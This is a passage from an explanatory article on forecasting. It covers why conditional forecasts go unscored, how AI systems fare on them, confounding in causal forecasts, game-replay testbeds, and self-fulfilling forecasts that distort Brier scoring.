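Many conditional forecasts are never scored. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists predicted how the US economy would develop under different rates of AI progress. They gave the most rapid scenario a 14% chance and predicted that, in that scenario, a job retraining program would raise labor force participation by one percentage point by 2030. They also gave the program a 10% chance of adoption. If the two conditions are independent, the chance that both will be met is 1.4%. Even if both were met, nobody would observe what participation would have been without the program.

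AI systems can answer conditional questions cheaply, and several forecasting companies offer this service. But Alexander reports that in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed partly to misunderstand the task. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. A good score on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a system will do well on conditional ones.

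A correct conditional forecast can also mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a decision. Suppose the economy has a 30% chance of weakening, and the central bank has a 90% chance of cutting interest rates if the economy weakens and a 20% chance if it doesn't.

| | Chance that unemployment rises after a cut | Without a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening economy | 60% | 70% |
| Healthy economy | 15% | 20% |
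| All cases, as they would occur | 45% | 23% |

A cut makes a rise in unemployment less likely in either kind of economy. But most cuts happen when the economy is weakening, so the correct forecast is a 45% chance that unemployment will rise if the bank cuts rates and a 23% chance if it doesn't. To find the causal effect, the forecaster has to give the two kinds of economy the same weights in both columns. With weights of 30% and 70%, the chance is 28.5% after a cut and 35% without one, so the cut lowers the risk by 6.5 percentage points.

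Alexander suggests that AI could do this on a larger scale by forecasting every combination of the variables that matter. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. The method works only if the list includes everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

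The Forecasting Research Institute uses *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which players build civilizations, as a setting where researchers can observe causal effects directly. A researcher can save a game, change one thing, such as whether two countries sign a treaty, and play on many times from each version. With 1,000 replays of each version, the measured effect on the chance of a war would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points, and researchers could score an AI's causal forecast against it.

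Real politics is harder to predict than a game with fixed rules. The argument for the method is that the gap between a system's ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in both settings. This is plausible but unproven, since it is much easier to list everything that could affect the outcome in a game than in politics.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. If a central bank forecasts high inflation and raises interest rates in response, inflation may stay low, and the forecast will have been useful even though it was wrong. Coroneo stresses that a central bank's job is to manage inflation and that its forecasts are tools for doing so. Publishing expected interest rates can also help shape what markets expect, and some evidence suggests that it influences the bank's own later decisions.

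A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose depositors read a trusted AI system's forecast of the risk that their bank will fail. If the forecast is zero, the real risk is 5%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real risk by 0.8 points. The only calibrated forecast is then 25%, because 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 25%. Publishing it makes failure five times as likely as publishing a forecast of zero would.

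In this case, the Brier score no longer rewards honest forecasting. A forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.1875, while a forecast of zero has a better expected score, 0.05, because the reassuring forecast also makes the bank safer. For questions like this, a contest would have to keep forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, much as the Federal Reserve does with its staff forecasts.

Expectations seem to have influenced work on the Millennium Prize problems too. According to Kahn, OpenAI decided to try the Navier–Stokes problem because of rumors that Anthropic was about to announce a solution. The rumors were wrong. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved only part of the problem with the help of AI. OpenAI's agents then solved the whole problem in about a week.
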